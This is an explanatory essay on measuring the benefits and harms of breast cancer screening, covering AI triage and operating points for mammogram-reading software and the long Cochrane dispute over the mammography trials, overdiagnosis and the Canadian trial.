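# Should AI triage of screening mammograms be judged by net benefit? The Cochrane dispute and the AI trials compared

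## How screening helps, how it harms and how each is measured

Breast cancer screening is the routine X-ray examination (mammography) of women who have no symptoms. European programmes invite women aged about 50 to 70 every two or three years, and specialists search the images for cancers too small to feel. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now do part of that work, and it can find cancers that people overlook. Finding more cancers does not necessarily do more good. Some of the extra cancers would have killed, but others would have been just as curable two years later or would never have caused any trouble.

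Doubts about the benefit of mammography screening predate AI. In 2000 and 2001, two researchers with Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, argued that most of the trials used to support screening were too flawed to show that it saves lives. In 2001 they added that screening leads to more aggressive treatment. The question of whether the benefit outweighs the harms now applies to AI readers too, and answering it requires attention to what each of the usual measures counts.

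### One thousand women

The figures for almost every step come from two screening programmes. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) followed 487,118 women in Norway for two years after a screening examination between 2006 and 2017. The German figures cover 3.1 million examinations and come from *Jahresbericht Evaluation 2023* (2025), the annual report of Kooperationsgemeinschaft Mammographie, which coordinates the national programme. In those years both countries invited women aged 50 to 69 every two years, recalled about 4% of those who came and found 6.2 cancers per 1,000, so the two sets of figures can be treated as if they came from one programme.

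A radiographer takes two X-ray images of each breast, and two radiologists each read them without knowing the other's assessment. This is called double reading and is the usual practice in Europe. In Norway, each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). Out of 1,000 women screened, about 897 get only 1s from both radiologists and are given the all-clear. The other 103 go to arbitration, which Norwegians call consensus. The two radiologists discuss the images, bring in a third if they cannot agree, and either dismiss the finding or recall the woman. They recall 41 women and dismiss the findings for the other 62.

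Of every 1,000 women screened in Germany, 40 are recalled for further tests. A physical examination, more X-ray images and ultrasound are enough to clear about 29 of them. The other 11 are advised to have a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample through a needle. Five of the 11 turn out not to have cancer and six do. Of those six, nearly five have invasive cancer, which has grown into the surrounding tissue, and about one has ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts.

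HSC Northern Ireland's *Breast Screening Programme Annual Report 2023-2024* (2026) reports that, of 468 women whose invasive cancers were found at screening, 83% had breast-conserving surgery, 13% had a mastectomy and 4% had no surgery. At those rates, our thousand women would have about four breast-conserving operations for invasive cancer, and every 3,000 women screened would have roughly two mastectomies. Doctors usually recommend treatment for DCIS as well.

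A woman can gain or lose at any of these points. Most of the 897 gain some justified reassurance, but one or two are falsely reassured. In Norway 1.9 women per 1,000 developed an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due. Of the 911 interval cancers, 735 followed an examination that both radiologists had passed as normal, 117 followed a dismissal at arbitration, and 59 followed a recall that had found nothing. They were more advanced than the cancers screening caught, with a median diameter of 19 mm against 13 mm, and 40% had reached the lymph nodes against 22%. An interval cancer does not necessarily mean that a reader made a mistake, because some tumours arise after the screen and others never show on a mammogram. Kooperationsgemeinschaft Mammographie's *Jahresbericht Evaluation 2022* separates these from tumours that a reader should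 have recognised. It counts between 1.3 and 1.9 interval cancers per 1,000 clear screens in the German regions with reliable data.

About 34 of the thousand are recalled and turn out not to have cancer. These false positives cause worry and take up time, and five of the 34 also have a needle biopsy. For the six with cancer, the result can be anything from a life saved to an unnecessary operation, and no one can tell which from the programme's records.

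### What the usual measures count

Among the Norwegian women, the cancer detection rate is 6.2 per 1,000 screened and the recall rate is 41 per 1,000. Few recalled women have cancer, so a high recall rate nearly always means many false alarms. *Monitoring and evaluation of breast cancer screening programmes*, a European list of indicators, therefore treats a high recall rate as a warning.

Sensitivity is the share of women with breast cancer whose cancer is diagnosed through screening. Nobody knows how many of the thousand women have cancer when they are screened, so researchers add the interval cancers to the cancers that screening found. That gives 8.1 women with cancer. Screening found 6.2 of them, so its sensitivity is 77%. Specificity is the share of women without breast cancer who correctly get the all-clear, which is about 958 out of 992, or 96.5%.

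Some of these figures are hard to compare between countries. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) gives a detection rate of 9.0 per 1,000 for 2024/25, almost 50% higher than Germany's. The difference does not necessarily mean that English readers are better, because English women wait three years between examinations and the English count has no upper age limit, so there are more cancers to find.

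Measured sensitivity depends on how long researchers follow women after screening. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) followed 45,602 women from two London centres for 39 months and counted even cancers found at the next screening round as missed. By that count, two human readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of 48%. The same readers had a sensitivity of 93% for the cancers found at the original screen.

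There is also a trap in comparing percentages. Since 992 of the thousand women have no cancer and eight do, one percentage point of specificity is ten women with a false alarm, while one point of sensitivity is a single cancer in about 12,000 women. This matters for the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that a trial agrees in advance to tolerate. Warren and colleagues set it at five points for both measures. On specificity that would have allowed some 50 extra false alarms per 1,000 women, more than doubling the number. (In the event, specificity with the software came out slightly higher than without it.)

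### Three tumours

All of these measures count every cancer equally. A hypothetical example of three women aged 60, each with a different tumour, shows what this misses. The growth rates are invented.

The first woman's tumour grows fast. Her January mammogram shows no sign of it, so no reader, human or machine, could have found it then. By November she has felt a lump. An extra examination would have helped only if it fell in the few months when the tumour was visible on a mammogram but she had not yet noticed it. Fast-growing tumours tend to be noticed between screening rounds, so they make up a smaller share of the cancers found by screening than of all breast cancers.

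The second woman's tumour grows slowly. A mammogram can show it at 60, and it would produce a lump at 63. Those three years are the lead time, the amount by which screening finds a cancer earlier than symptoms would have. Lead time makes a benefit possible but doesn't guarantee one. If the tumour would have spread at 62, the diagnosis at 60 may save her life. If it would still have been curable at 63, she perhaps has a smaller operation but spends three more years as a patient. If it had already spread by 60, she dies at 68 with or without screening. Her survival after diagnosis is then eight years with screening and five without, even though she lives no longer. Trials of screening therefore compare deaths between whole groups of women and ignore how long patients survive after diagnosis.

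The third woman has a small DCIS that would have stayed in its duct until she died of a stroke at 81. Screening finds it, a surgeon removes it, and she spends 21 years as a survivor of breast cancer. This is overdiagnosis, the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death in the woman's lifetime. It differs from a false positive because the cancer is real and the pathologist diagnosed it correctly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) remark in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* that discussions of screening often confuse the two. A false positive ends when further tests come back clear, whereas an overdiagnosed woman remains a cancer survivor and will reasonably believe that the mammogram saved her.

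Not all DCIS is overdiagnosed, since some of it becomes invasive, and an invasive tumour can itself be overdiagnosed, for example in a woman with severe heart disease who may die before it causes symptoms. Kooperationsgemeinschaft Mammographie acknowledges that there is currently no way to tell whether or when a given DCIS will become invasive, which is why doctors generally treat it. *Quantification of overdiagnosis in randomised trials of cancer screening* (Voss, Krag and colleagues, 2023) makes the more general point that a clinician cannot identify an overdiagnosed patient, because nobody can observe what her cancer would have done without screening.

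Overdiagnosis can't be identified in an individual woman, but it can be estimated by comparing groups. A trial can screen one group for several years, leave a similar group unscreened, and then follow both. When screening stops, more cancers have been diagnosed in the screened group, because screening finds both slow-growing tumours and harmless ones. Over the following years the slow-growing tumours appear as lumps in the unscreened group and the gap narrows, but the harmless ones never appear. Any excess that remains after the lead time has run out is overdiagnosis. Voss and colleagues describe two errors in measuring it: screening the comparison group as well, which hides part of the excess, and ending the follow-up too soon, which exaggerates it. The true figure is disputed, though HSC Northern Ireland uses an independent British review's estimate of three overdiagnosed women for every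 death that screening prevents.

### Why an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success

If a new reader found every cancer the old ones found among the 1,000 Norwegian women, plus one tumour like the third woman's, the detection rate would rise from 6.2 to 7.2 per 1,000. Sensitivity would rise from 77% to 79%, because the extra tumour would be added to both the cancers found and the total. Specificity would not fall, because the woman would now be counted among those with cancer. The share of recalls that end in a cancer diagnosis would rise from 15% to 17%. Every measure of accuracy would be as good as before or better, but the only effect on the women would be that one had an unnecessary operation.

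The same is true of measures of early stage. Before Germany had a screening programme, DCIS made up about 7% of breast cancers in the age group; at repeat screening examinations it now makes up 18%. European guidelines recommend a share above 15% and set no ceiling, on the reasoning that many early tumours are a sign of high sensitivity. Kooperationsgemeinschaft Mammographie concedes that DCIS is controversial for this reason but cites evidence on the other side. In German studies, most of the additional DCIS was of the types more likely to become invasive, and Stephen Duffy's British group found one fewer invasive interval cancer for every three cases of DCIS that screening detected. If that relation is causal, the benefit is substantial, but it is still unknown whether the other two cases would ever have caused harm.

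Quality standards focus mainly on accuracy. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists 20 measures from 11 sets of guidelines for breast screening, of which 15 concern accuracy, three safety and two the adequacy of the test. All 11 guidelines include the recall rate and ten include the detection rate, but only seven include interval cancers. A practical reason for this focus is that a programme can count false alarms from its own records within months, but has no record of which women were overdiagnosed.

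Interval cancers are more informative here than the detection rate, because their number should fall if screening finds more dangerous tumours and is unaffected if it finds more tumours that would never have surfaced. That makes them a reasonable surrogate outcome, an early measure that researchers use in place of deaths, the outcome that matters. But fewer interval cancers may not mean fewer deaths, because a tumour found a year before it would have produced a lump may already have spread, or may have been curable at either date.

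Deaths take far longer to count, and the result depends on the method. Germany's evaluation of breast cancer mortality took 12 years. Kooperationsgemeinschaft Mammographie summarises it as 20 to 30% fewer breast cancer deaths among women who took part. KVH-Journal's *Evaluation der Brustkrebsmortalität im deutschen Mammographie-Screening Programm* (2026) reports that the analysis the evaluators consider much more valid gave a 16% reduction.

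### The score and the operating point

An AI reader is a neural network, a program with a very large number of internal settings that its developers adjust using past mammograms with known outcomes. It gives each new mammogram a score, which is higher the more the images resemble those of women who had cancer. The score need not be a probability. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's system on British mammograms and found that its scores did not perfectly match the actual risk of cancer. Someone has to choose the score above which the software flags an examination, called the operating point. Google's system takes the four standard images, applies the operating point, and returns a yes or no for the woman and for each breast, with outlines around the suspicious regions.

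Lowering the operating point puts more women above it. Most of them do not have cancer, because cancer is rare, but a few do. Human readers also have something like an operating point, which is unwritten and varies from place to place. *Detection and interval cancer rates during the transition from screen-film to digital* covers 7.3 million Dutch examinations from 2004 to 2011, when radiologists there recalled few women. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch women who had digital mammograms, with a recall rate twice as high.

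| Per 1,000 women screened | Netherlands, 2004–2011 | Netherlands, 99,013 women | Norway, 2006–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 17.8 | 36.0 | 40.6 |
| Cancers found | 5.7 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| False positives | 12.1 | 28.9 | 34.4 |
| Interval cancers | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 81% | 77% |
| Specificity | 98.8% | about 97% | 96.5% |

The second Dutch group had 1.4 more cancers found and 17 more false alarms than the first, or about 12 false alarms for each additional cancer. Interval cancers fell by only 0.6. The comparison is rough, because much of the earlier screening still used film and the women were not the same, but the result is what we would expect from the three tumours: some of the additional cancers would have surfaced before the next round, and others later or never. Norway recalled more women than either Dutch group but found fewer cancers than the second, so detection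 depends on more than how readily women are recalled. Kooperationsgemeinschaft Mammographie also notes that detection rises with recall only up to a point.

The trade-off is easier to see with software, because someone can change the operating point and nothing else. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, without affecting anyone's care. They had set the operating points using mammograms from years earlier. After about two weeks, the software was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the operating points without changing the network, and in the next period the software flagged 6.7% and 10%. Newer X-ray equipment probably explained part of the initial excess. In the team's older data, the software had flagged 10.9% of examinations from one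 recent machine and 6.3% from its predecessor.

The team did not yet know which women would develop cancer, so it chose the new operating points by the number of flags. The software's flag rate was to exceed the first reader's by no more than two percentage points, and arbitration was to stay below two and a half times its usual volume. The second service missed the first target even after the change. These limits are sensible for a busy clinic, but they do not settle how many false alarms are acceptable for finding one more cancer. Every operating point implies an answer to that question. Calculating net benefit, which subtracts harms from benefits on one scale and weights each harm by how much it matters, requires people to state their answer.

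### Where the software enters

In AI triage, the AI's score determines how many radiologists read a mammogram. Typically, as in Sweden's MASAI trial, one radiologist reads low-scoring examinations and two read high-scoring ones. In the Norwegian data, only one radiologist had suspected 23% of the cancers found at screening. That is 1.4 per 1,000 women, so removing one of the two readers at random would miss about 0.7 per 1,000. Triage works if very few of those cancers are in low-scoring examinations. The health effect of missing them is less clear. Cancers that only one radiologist suspected were smaller than the rest (a median of 11 mm against 14 mm), had spread to the lymph nodes less often, and were more often DCIS (25% against 16%). They are likely to include some of the most useful early detections and also a good deal of the overdiagnosis.

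A more radical form of triage removes the lowest-scoring examinations from human reading. This saves the most labour, because the great majority of screened women do not have breast cancer. But a cancer that scores below the threshold goes undetected until the woman notices a lump or attends her next screening round, so the method's safety depends heavily on how low the threshold is set.

Software can also replace the second reader. The radiologist and the software each assess the mammogram, and arbitration settles disagreements. Warren and colleagues tested this on past examinations, with 22 readers arbitrating afresh. Before arbitration, the radiologist or the software had flagged 32% of the women who later developed interval cancers, compared with 15% for two radiologists. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. The arbitrators had dismissed most of the extra cancers, sometimes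 understandably, because in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose position was on record, the software had flagged the right woman but failed to mark the tumour.

When AI is used as an added reader, double reading continues unchanged. The software checks the examinations that both radiologists have passed as normal and sends the most suspicious back for another look. Most missed cancers are probably in this group, which accounted for 735 of 911 interval cancers in Norway. As long as the radiologists read as carefully as before, the software cannot cause any cancers to be missed. It can only add to the cancers found, the false alarms and the overdiagnoses, and it saves no work.

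Finally, the software may only mark the image or show its score, while a radiologist decides. The operating point then controls how many marks appear, and the result depends on how the radiologist responds to them. A mark can draw attention to a tumour or to a harmless shadow, and a radiologist who relies on the marks may search the unmarked areas less thoroughly. Computer-aided detection, which spread through American clinics long before current AI, worked this way. Screening programmes can also combine these arrangements, for instance by using the score for triage and then showing the marks to whoever reads the examination.

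## The Cochrane reviews of mammography, 2000 to 2025

In 1999 a Swedish study found no effect of 14 years of screening on deaths from breast cancer, and the Danish Board of Health asked Peter Gøtzsche, a physician and one of Cochrane's founders, to examine the randomised trials. He and the statistician Ole Olsen published their findings in *The Lancet* in January 2000. The argument that followed was still going in the summer of 2025 and mixed together three questions: whether screening saves lives, how much harm it does, and whether a review of the evidence has to report the harm.

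Almost all the evidence comes from eight trials in Europe and North America, which began between 1963 and 1991 and involved some 600,000 women. Each trial randomly assigned women to be invited to screening or to receive usual care, then counted the deaths in both groups. A trial in New York and the Two-County trial in Sweden had reported about a third fewer breast cancer deaths in the invited group, and governments set up national programmes mainly because of those two trials.

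### Two versions of one review

The 2000 paper concluded that there was no reliable evidence that screening reduces mortality. One cause for alarm was that women invited to screening in the Swedish trials died 6% more often, from all causes together, than women in the control groups. Screening is very unlikely to have caused this, so the groups probably differed from the start. *Screening for breast cancer with mammography* (Gøtzsche and Jørgensen, 2013) recounts that the Swedish researchers found the difference disappeared once they adjusted for age. This explained the 6%, but it also confirmed that the groups had not been alike.

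The editors of the Cochrane Breast Cancer Group pointed out that they had not assessed the paper and that it was not a Cochrane review. The Danish board then paid for one, which came out in two versions in October 2001.

The official version, *Screening for breast cancer with mammography* (2001), gives two sets of results. In the two trials that the authors considered best, women in the screened groups were 3% less likely to die of breast cancer, with a margin of error ranging from 18% less likely to 14% more likely. In all the trials that they had not rejected as flawed, the reduction was 20%. In the other version, a letter to *The Lancet* titled *Cochrane review on screening for breast cancer with mammography*, Olsen and Gøtzsche (2001) used additional data to argue that screening leads to more aggressive treatment.

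Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, explained the discrepancy in an editorial, which the radiology news site AuntMinnie quotes in *ACR disputes Danish mammo study*. He wrote that the Cochrane editors had found the conclusions unwelcome and had added statements to the abstract that supported screening. Gøtzsche, in *Cochrane on a Suicide Mission*, a bitter article about his later dealings with the organisation, adds that the editors refused to include overdiagnosis and overtreatment, although the protocol they had accepted listed both. He attributes the refusal to a financial interest, because the centre that funded the group also offered screening, but he was a party to the dispute and this is his view of the editors' motives.

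The official abstract supports part of his account. Its stated aim is to assess the effect of screening on mortality and morbidity (illness and injury), but its results cover only deaths. Including the figures that favour screening is easy to defend, since readers are entitled to know the pooled results of the usable trials, but leaving out a harm that the review had set out to measure is much harder to justify. Cochrane gave way after five years of complaints from Gøtzsche and included the harms in the 2006 edition.

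Most of the reaction in 2001 was about whether screening saves lives. The American College of Radiology dismissed the work as "incompetent statistical analysis". László Tabár, who led the Two-County trial, told AuntMinnie that the authors had cheated *The Lancet* by not disclosing the Cochrane group's disagreement (*Danish mammographers exclude dissenting opinion*). The NHS Breast Screening Programme (2001) replied in more detail. It pointed out that the authors had examined the same seven trials as before and had mainly changed the quality grades. It argued that many researchers would rate all seven as similar in quality, and that together the trials clearly showed a benefit. A summit of specialists in Milan in June 2002 also concluded that screening works, according to Cancer World (2017).

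### How the authors graded the trials

Researchers can attribute a difference in deaths to screening only if the two groups in a trial were alike at the start. That requires assigning women by a method nobody can influence and excluding women from both groups by the same rules. Gøtzsche and his co-authors checked each trial for both.

The two groups in the Edinburgh trial were badly mismatched. Its researchers assigned about 87 general practices, rather than individual women, and some practices later changed groups. In the screened group, 53% of women belonged to the highest socioeconomic level, compared with 26% in the control group. The screened group also had 26% fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease, which mammography cannot prevent. The Cochrane reviewers excluded the trial from their calculations.

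The New York trial had a subtler problem in how it excluded women who had already had breast cancer. Its researchers found out about earlier cancers more easily when a woman came for screening. According to Gøtzsche and Jørgensen, the trial excluded 853 women from the screened group and only 336 from the control group. Some women with earlier cancers could therefore have stayed in the control group, where their deaths from those cancers would make screening look more effective than it was. The researchers said they had identified nearly all such cases among the women who died of breast cancer, but they published no data on this.

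In the Two-County trial, the researchers assigned 45 districts, and the reported number of women varied between publications. Breast cancer mortality in one county's control group was almost twice that in the other's. The Cochrane reviewers classed the Two-County, New York, Stockholm and Göteborg trials as less adequately randomised. They considered three trials adequately randomised: Malmö, Canada and a British trial of women aged about 40, which they added in 2009. In the Canadian trial, the two groups of women in their forties numbered 25,214 and 25,216 and were similar in age and nine other characteristics.

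The 2013 edition gives the results as relative risks. A relative risk of 0.90 means 10% fewer events in the screened group, and the range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the values that fit the data.

| Outcome | Adequately randomised trials | Less adequately randomised trials |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer deaths, 7 years | 0.93 (0.79–1.09) | 0.71 (0.61–0.83) |
| Breast cancer deaths, 13 years | 0.90 (0.79–1.02) | 0.75 (0.67–0.83) |
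| Deaths from any cancer | 1.02 (0.95–1.10) | judged unreliable |
| Deaths from any cause, 13 years | 0.99 (0.95–1.03) | judged unreliable |
| Breast operations of all kinds | 1.31 (1.22–1.42) | 1.42 (1.26–1.61) |
| Mastectomies | 1.20 (1.08–1.32) | 1.21 (1.06–1.38) |

Across all seven trials, the relative risk of dying of breast cancer within 13 years was 0.81. It was 0.90 in the adequate trials and 0.75 in the others, and a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. The result for the adequate trials is not statistically significant, because its confidence interval just includes 1, but it is consistent with both a 21% reduction and no reduction.

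The Cochrane review attributes the gap to bias, with good reason. If better screening explained the larger effects, they should have come from the trials with the best mammography. But the New York trial had poor equipment, and the Two-County trial took only one image of each breast and waited two or three years between examinations.

Age doesn't explain the gap. The adequate trials included many women in their forties, who may benefit less, but the gap was even wider among women of 50 and over (0.94 against 0.70). The design of the Canadian trial is a more serious possible explanation. Only Malmö and Canada provide adequate evidence on these older women, and in Canada every woman in her fifties, in both groups, had a yearly physical examination of her breasts. The Canadian trial therefore measured what mammography adds to a careful physical examination, so a benefit was harder to show than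 in the other trials.

In 2004 the statistician David Freedman and two colleagues objected to the whole procedure, arguing that Gøtzsche and Olsen had discounted the trials that found a benefit as poor, pooled the rest, and misread the trial reports when judging quality. Anyone who grades trials after seeing the results may indeed grade the unwelcome ones more harshly. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen respond by citing an earlier blinded assessment of the trials' methods, in which researchers also rated the Canadian trial highly and the Two-County trial poorly.

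The Cochrane review prompted the US Preventive Services Task Force to conduct its own review of the trials in 2002. The Task Force found similar flaws and remarked that the benefit was so small that "biases in the trials could erase or create it". It still estimated that screening reduced breast cancer deaths by 16%, and recommended it. The Task Force and the Cochrane reviewers disagreed less about the trials than about what to do with flawed evidence.

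### Why the authors distrusted deaths from breast cancer

Even when a trial's groups are perfectly matched, someone has to decide what each woman died of. Other Swedish researchers say the people who decided this in the Two-County trial knew which group each woman was in, though Tabár disputes it. For one of the two counties, Östergötland, his team reported 24% fewer breast cancer deaths. A later analysis using causes of death from Sweden's official register found 10% fewer.

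The authors argue that hiding each woman's group from the assessors does not solve the problem, because screening changes the evidence they see. A woman whose cancer was found early will often have had a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and spares the breast, followed by radiotherapy, which cuts local recurrence by about two-thirds. If she later dies of an unclear illness, she is less likely than a woman in the control group to have visible cancer in the breast, so the assessors are less likely to attribute her death to breast cancer. Olsen told innovations-report for *Breast cancer screens scrutinised* that deaths might be "relabelled" in this way. In one Swedish reassessment, a committee that did not know which group each woman was in changed the count of breast cancer deaths from 419 to 418 among screened women and from 409 to 425 among the controls, and all 17 changes favoured screening.

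Treatment can also cause deaths. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen cite a pooled analysis in which radiotherapy raised deaths from heart disease by 27% and deaths from lung cancer by 78%. If radiotherapy kills an overdiagnosed woman in one of these ways, screening has caused her death, but the trial records it as a death from heart disease or lung cancer.

The review checked for bias by comparing deaths from all cancers together, a count that does not depend on which cancer the assessor names as the cause. After seven years, the less adequately randomised trials showed 29% fewer breast cancer deaths with screening. If that figure were right, deaths from all cancers should have fallen by about 5%. They did not fall (relative risk 1.00, range 0.96 to 1.05), and chance would produce such a shortfall only about one time in fifty.

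This is a clever test, but it relies on cancer-death figures that the review elsewhere calls unreliable. The review is also inconsistent about analyses limited to women diagnosed with breast cancer. Among such women in the Two-County trial, those in the screened group died of other cancers 2.4 times as often as those in the control group (uncertainty range 1.0 to 5.9), which the review takes as direct evidence of relabelling. But when Tabár's team compared all deaths among diagnosed women and found fewer with screening, the review dismissed that kind of analysis as very unreliable. Some relabelling probably did happen, but these data cannot show whether it explains a small part of the apparent benefit or most of it.

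### Counting every death

Counting deaths from any cause avoids having to classify each death and includes deaths caused by treatment. After 13 years, the relative risk of death from any cause in the adequate trials was 0.99. The June 2024 preprint version of the review, also titled *Screening for breast cancer with mammography*, has 24 years of follow-up for two of the trials and gives a relative risk of 1.01 (0.99 to 1.04). Gøtzsche concludes that screening does not save lives.

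The trials cannot show whether screening reduces deaths from all causes, because breast cancer causes only a small share of them. In the control groups of the adequate trials, about 33 women in 10,000 died of breast cancer within 13 years, and about 328 died of any cause. If screening prevented 15% of the breast cancer deaths, it would save five women in 10,000 and reduce all deaths by 1.5%. The trial results are too imprecise to detect a reduction that small, since they are compatible with anything from 5% fewer deaths to 3% more. A trial would need about two million women in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The longer follow-up does not help much, because about 765 women in 10,000 had died by then, and five lives would be less than 0.7% of that total. The official 2001 abstract acknowledges that the trials were too small for this outcome. The results do make a large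 effect on overall mortality unlikely in either direction.

Gøtzsche and Olsen called for new trials with deaths from any cause as the main outcome. The NHS Breast Screening Programme replied that it would be unethical to leave a control group unscreened in a country where screening was so established. The nearest equivalent is a British trial of extra screening for women aged 47 to 49 and 71 to 73. It began in 2010, aimed to include three million women and was due to run until the end of 2026.

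Defenders of screening also objected that averaging over the whole follow-up dilutes any later benefit, because screening cannot prevent many deaths in its first years. The NHS Breast Screening Programme pointed to a reanalysis in *The Lancet* in February 2002, which found 55% fewer breast cancer deaths among women who entered at 55 or older, counted 8 to 11 years after screening. The general point is sound, but the 55% is less convincing because it comes from one age group and one stretch of follow-up in a reanalysis, and such a selection can easily exaggerate an effect.

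### The harms and the figures per 2,000 women

The trials give clearer evidence about surgery than about deaths. In the adequate trials, women in the screened groups had 31% more breast operations and 20% more mastectomies. This contradicts a popular argument that early detection spares women mastectomies. In 2001 the NHS programme objected that the treatment data came from small subgroups in two poor trials and that more aggressive treatment might do good. The first objection does not apply to the later figures, which come from the whole of the Canadian and Malmö trials. The second has some merit, since an operation should not be counted as a harm if it saves the woman's life.

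Lead time also inflates the count of operations, at least while screening continues. The Cochrane reviewers reply that the excess persisted after an average of seven years in Canada and nine in Malmö. But Malmö was still screening then, so some of its extra operations must have been early rather than unnecessary.

The review's best-known summary is based on these results. For every 2,000 women invited to screening over ten years, one will avoid dying of breast cancer, ten healthy women will become cancer patients and be treated unnecessarily, and more than 200 will suffer considerable psychological distress because of false alarms. The news site ecancer misreported the last figure as 2,000, which would be every woman invited.

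The estimate of one death avoided per 2,000 women assumes that screening reduces breast cancer deaths by 15%. Over seven years, 384 of the 173,061 women in the control groups of the adequate trials died of breast cancer, and 15% of those deaths is 0.7 per 2,000 women. The adequate trials pointed to a 10% reduction and all the trials together to 19%. As a check, the reviewers note that tumours in the screened groups were on average 5 mm smaller, which would predict a reduction of about 12%. The American task force's similar estimate of 16% gave one death prevented for every 1,224 women over 14 years, which shows how much the headline figure depends on the period and the women chosen.

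The figure of ten overdiagnosed women comes from a similar calculation. It takes 30% of the 1,083 breast operations, described as cancers, among 66,154 women in the control groups, which gives 9.8 per 2,000. The 2024 preprint also counts diagnoses and finds 142 per 10,000 women with screening and 113 without, or about six extra per 2,000. That count includes the British trial, whose women were younger and had fewer cancers, so it doesn't simply replace the ten. Later estimates of overdiagnosis vary widely, and a British panel in 2012 preferred a smaller one than Cochrane's.

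Gøtzsche and Jørgensen estimate that a woman is ten times as likely to be seriously harmed through overdiagnosis as to benefit from screening. This ratio compares numbers of women and ignores severity, although a death is worse than an unnecessary operation. No trial can determine how many unnecessary operations are acceptable to save one life. Jørgensen agrees in his doctoral thesis (2013), writing that benefits and harms have to be weighed but that the weighing is a value judgment without a correct answer.

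### What women were told

If the decision to be screened depends on a woman's values, she needs to know both the benefits and the harms. Jørgensen and Gøtzsche therefore examined what screening programmes told women, first on websites and then in letters of invitation. They found that the letters often gave the benefit as a percentage, typically about twice the 15 or 16% in the systematic reviews. The letters urged women to attend and usually left out overdiagnosis. Some also promised less radical surgery.

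The largest effect in the pooled Swedish trials was a 29% reduction in breast cancer deaths among women aged 50 to 69. This amounted to one fewer death per 1,000 women invited over ten years. The 29% figure is correct, but a woman who reads only that may well think that screening will save almost a third of those who attend.

When leaflets did mention overdiagnosis, they tended to say that nobody knew how many women it affected. Jørgensen answers that the estimates of benefit come from the same trials and are also uncertain, so uncertainty cannot justify giving a number for benefit but not for overdiagnosis. The argument seems logically right to me, and others reached similar conclusions without sharing the Cochrane authors' view of the trials.

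Thornton, Edwards and Baum argued in *Women need better information about routine mammography* (2003) that scientists would keep disagreeing about the benefits, but that the decision whether to be screened ultimately belonged to women.

The Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen published its own leaflet, which Gøtzsche and his colleagues had tested on general practitioners and lay people. In Britain the NHS replaced its leaflet. Only a year later, it announced that it would rewrite the new one and commission an independent review of the evidence. McPherson (2011), in *We need scientific consensus founded on all the evidence*, welcomed the review as long overdue. Jørgensen believes that his group's research contributed to both decisions. By then the Cochrane authors had largely won the argument that women should be told about the harms, and even strong supporters of screening, who had once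 regarded overdiagnosis as a minor matter confined to DCIS, accepted that it also occurs with invasive cancer.

### The dispute over the Canadian trials

The dispute over lives saved continued, and much of it concerned a Canadian study. When the researchers published 25 years of follow-up in 2014, the American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging called the study "incredibly flawed", as AuntMinnie reported in *New data from Canadian study revive breast screening battle*.

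The main complaint is that a nurse or doctor examined each woman's breasts before she was assigned to a group. A coordinator then entered her name on the next line of a list that already showed the group for that line. If the examination had found a lump, a well-meaning coordinator might have made sure she got a mammogram. The screened group would then have included more women with advanced cancers, whose deaths would have hidden any benefit of screening. Critics pointed out that, among women in their forties, the screened group did start with more cancers that had reached the lymph nodes.

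Gøtzsche and Jørgensen think mammography itself explains this, because doctors examined cancers in the control group less thoroughly. Of the women whose lymph nodes were supposedly clear, 47% in the control group died of breast cancer, against 28% in the mammography group, so doctors had probably missed some affected nodes. Excluding deaths from the disputed cancers did not change the result. Cornelia Baines, one of the trial's leaders, added that a coordinator had nothing to gain by skipping a line, since she never knew when the next woman of the right age would arrive.

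The physicist Martin Yaffe of the University of Toronto made new allegations in 2021, based on interviews with former staff. He set out the case again in *University of Toronto should take action on flawed breast screening study*. The university appointed three outside experts, who interviewed 15 people. They could not find the original allocation books, and a research coordinator who had given evidence for the complaint repeatedly cancelled interviews and never spoke to them. One of the complaint's informants had not worked on the trial. The only eyewitness they interviewed was a technologist who had worked about ten shifts in 1985. She described women with lumps being added to her list while others were removed.

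*Expert review Panel* (2024), by the panel's chair, Kalager, concluded that the new information had no credible scientific impact on the trial's reliability. Kalager had once headed Norway's screening programme, had written an editorial on the same trial entitled "Too much mammography", and had published with Baines. The other two members, Boutron and Jüni, declined to sign her report. Their *Statement by Prof. Isabelle Boutron and Prof. Peter Jüni concerning the Report* (2025) instead said that the procedure had been open to manipulation but that any manipulation could have had only a trivial effect. Yaffe told Retraction Watch that Kalager's report read more like a defence of the trial than an impartial review (*Panel upholds results of contested U Toronto mammography study*, 2025).

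Boutron and Jüni's wording fits the evidence best. It supports using the Canadian results but makes it difficult to judge the trial's allocation concealment sound, as the Cochrane review does. A list that shows the next assignment in advance is a recognised weakness, whether or not anyone exploited it.

### The update that Cochrane rejected

This disagreement resurfaced when Gøtzsche and Jørgensen tried to update their review with data on more deaths from two of the better trials. Most of what is known about the process comes from Gøtzsche, whom Cochrane had by then expelled. He has posted the correspondence online and quotes Cochrane's reasons from it. The first comments, which contained 91 points, arrived in February 2024. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen revised the text and posted it as a preprint in June, against the advice of a Cochrane editor. A second round of comments followed in August. Cochrane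 rejected the update on 26 February 2025, with 62 pages of comments, and turned down the appeal on 5 June.

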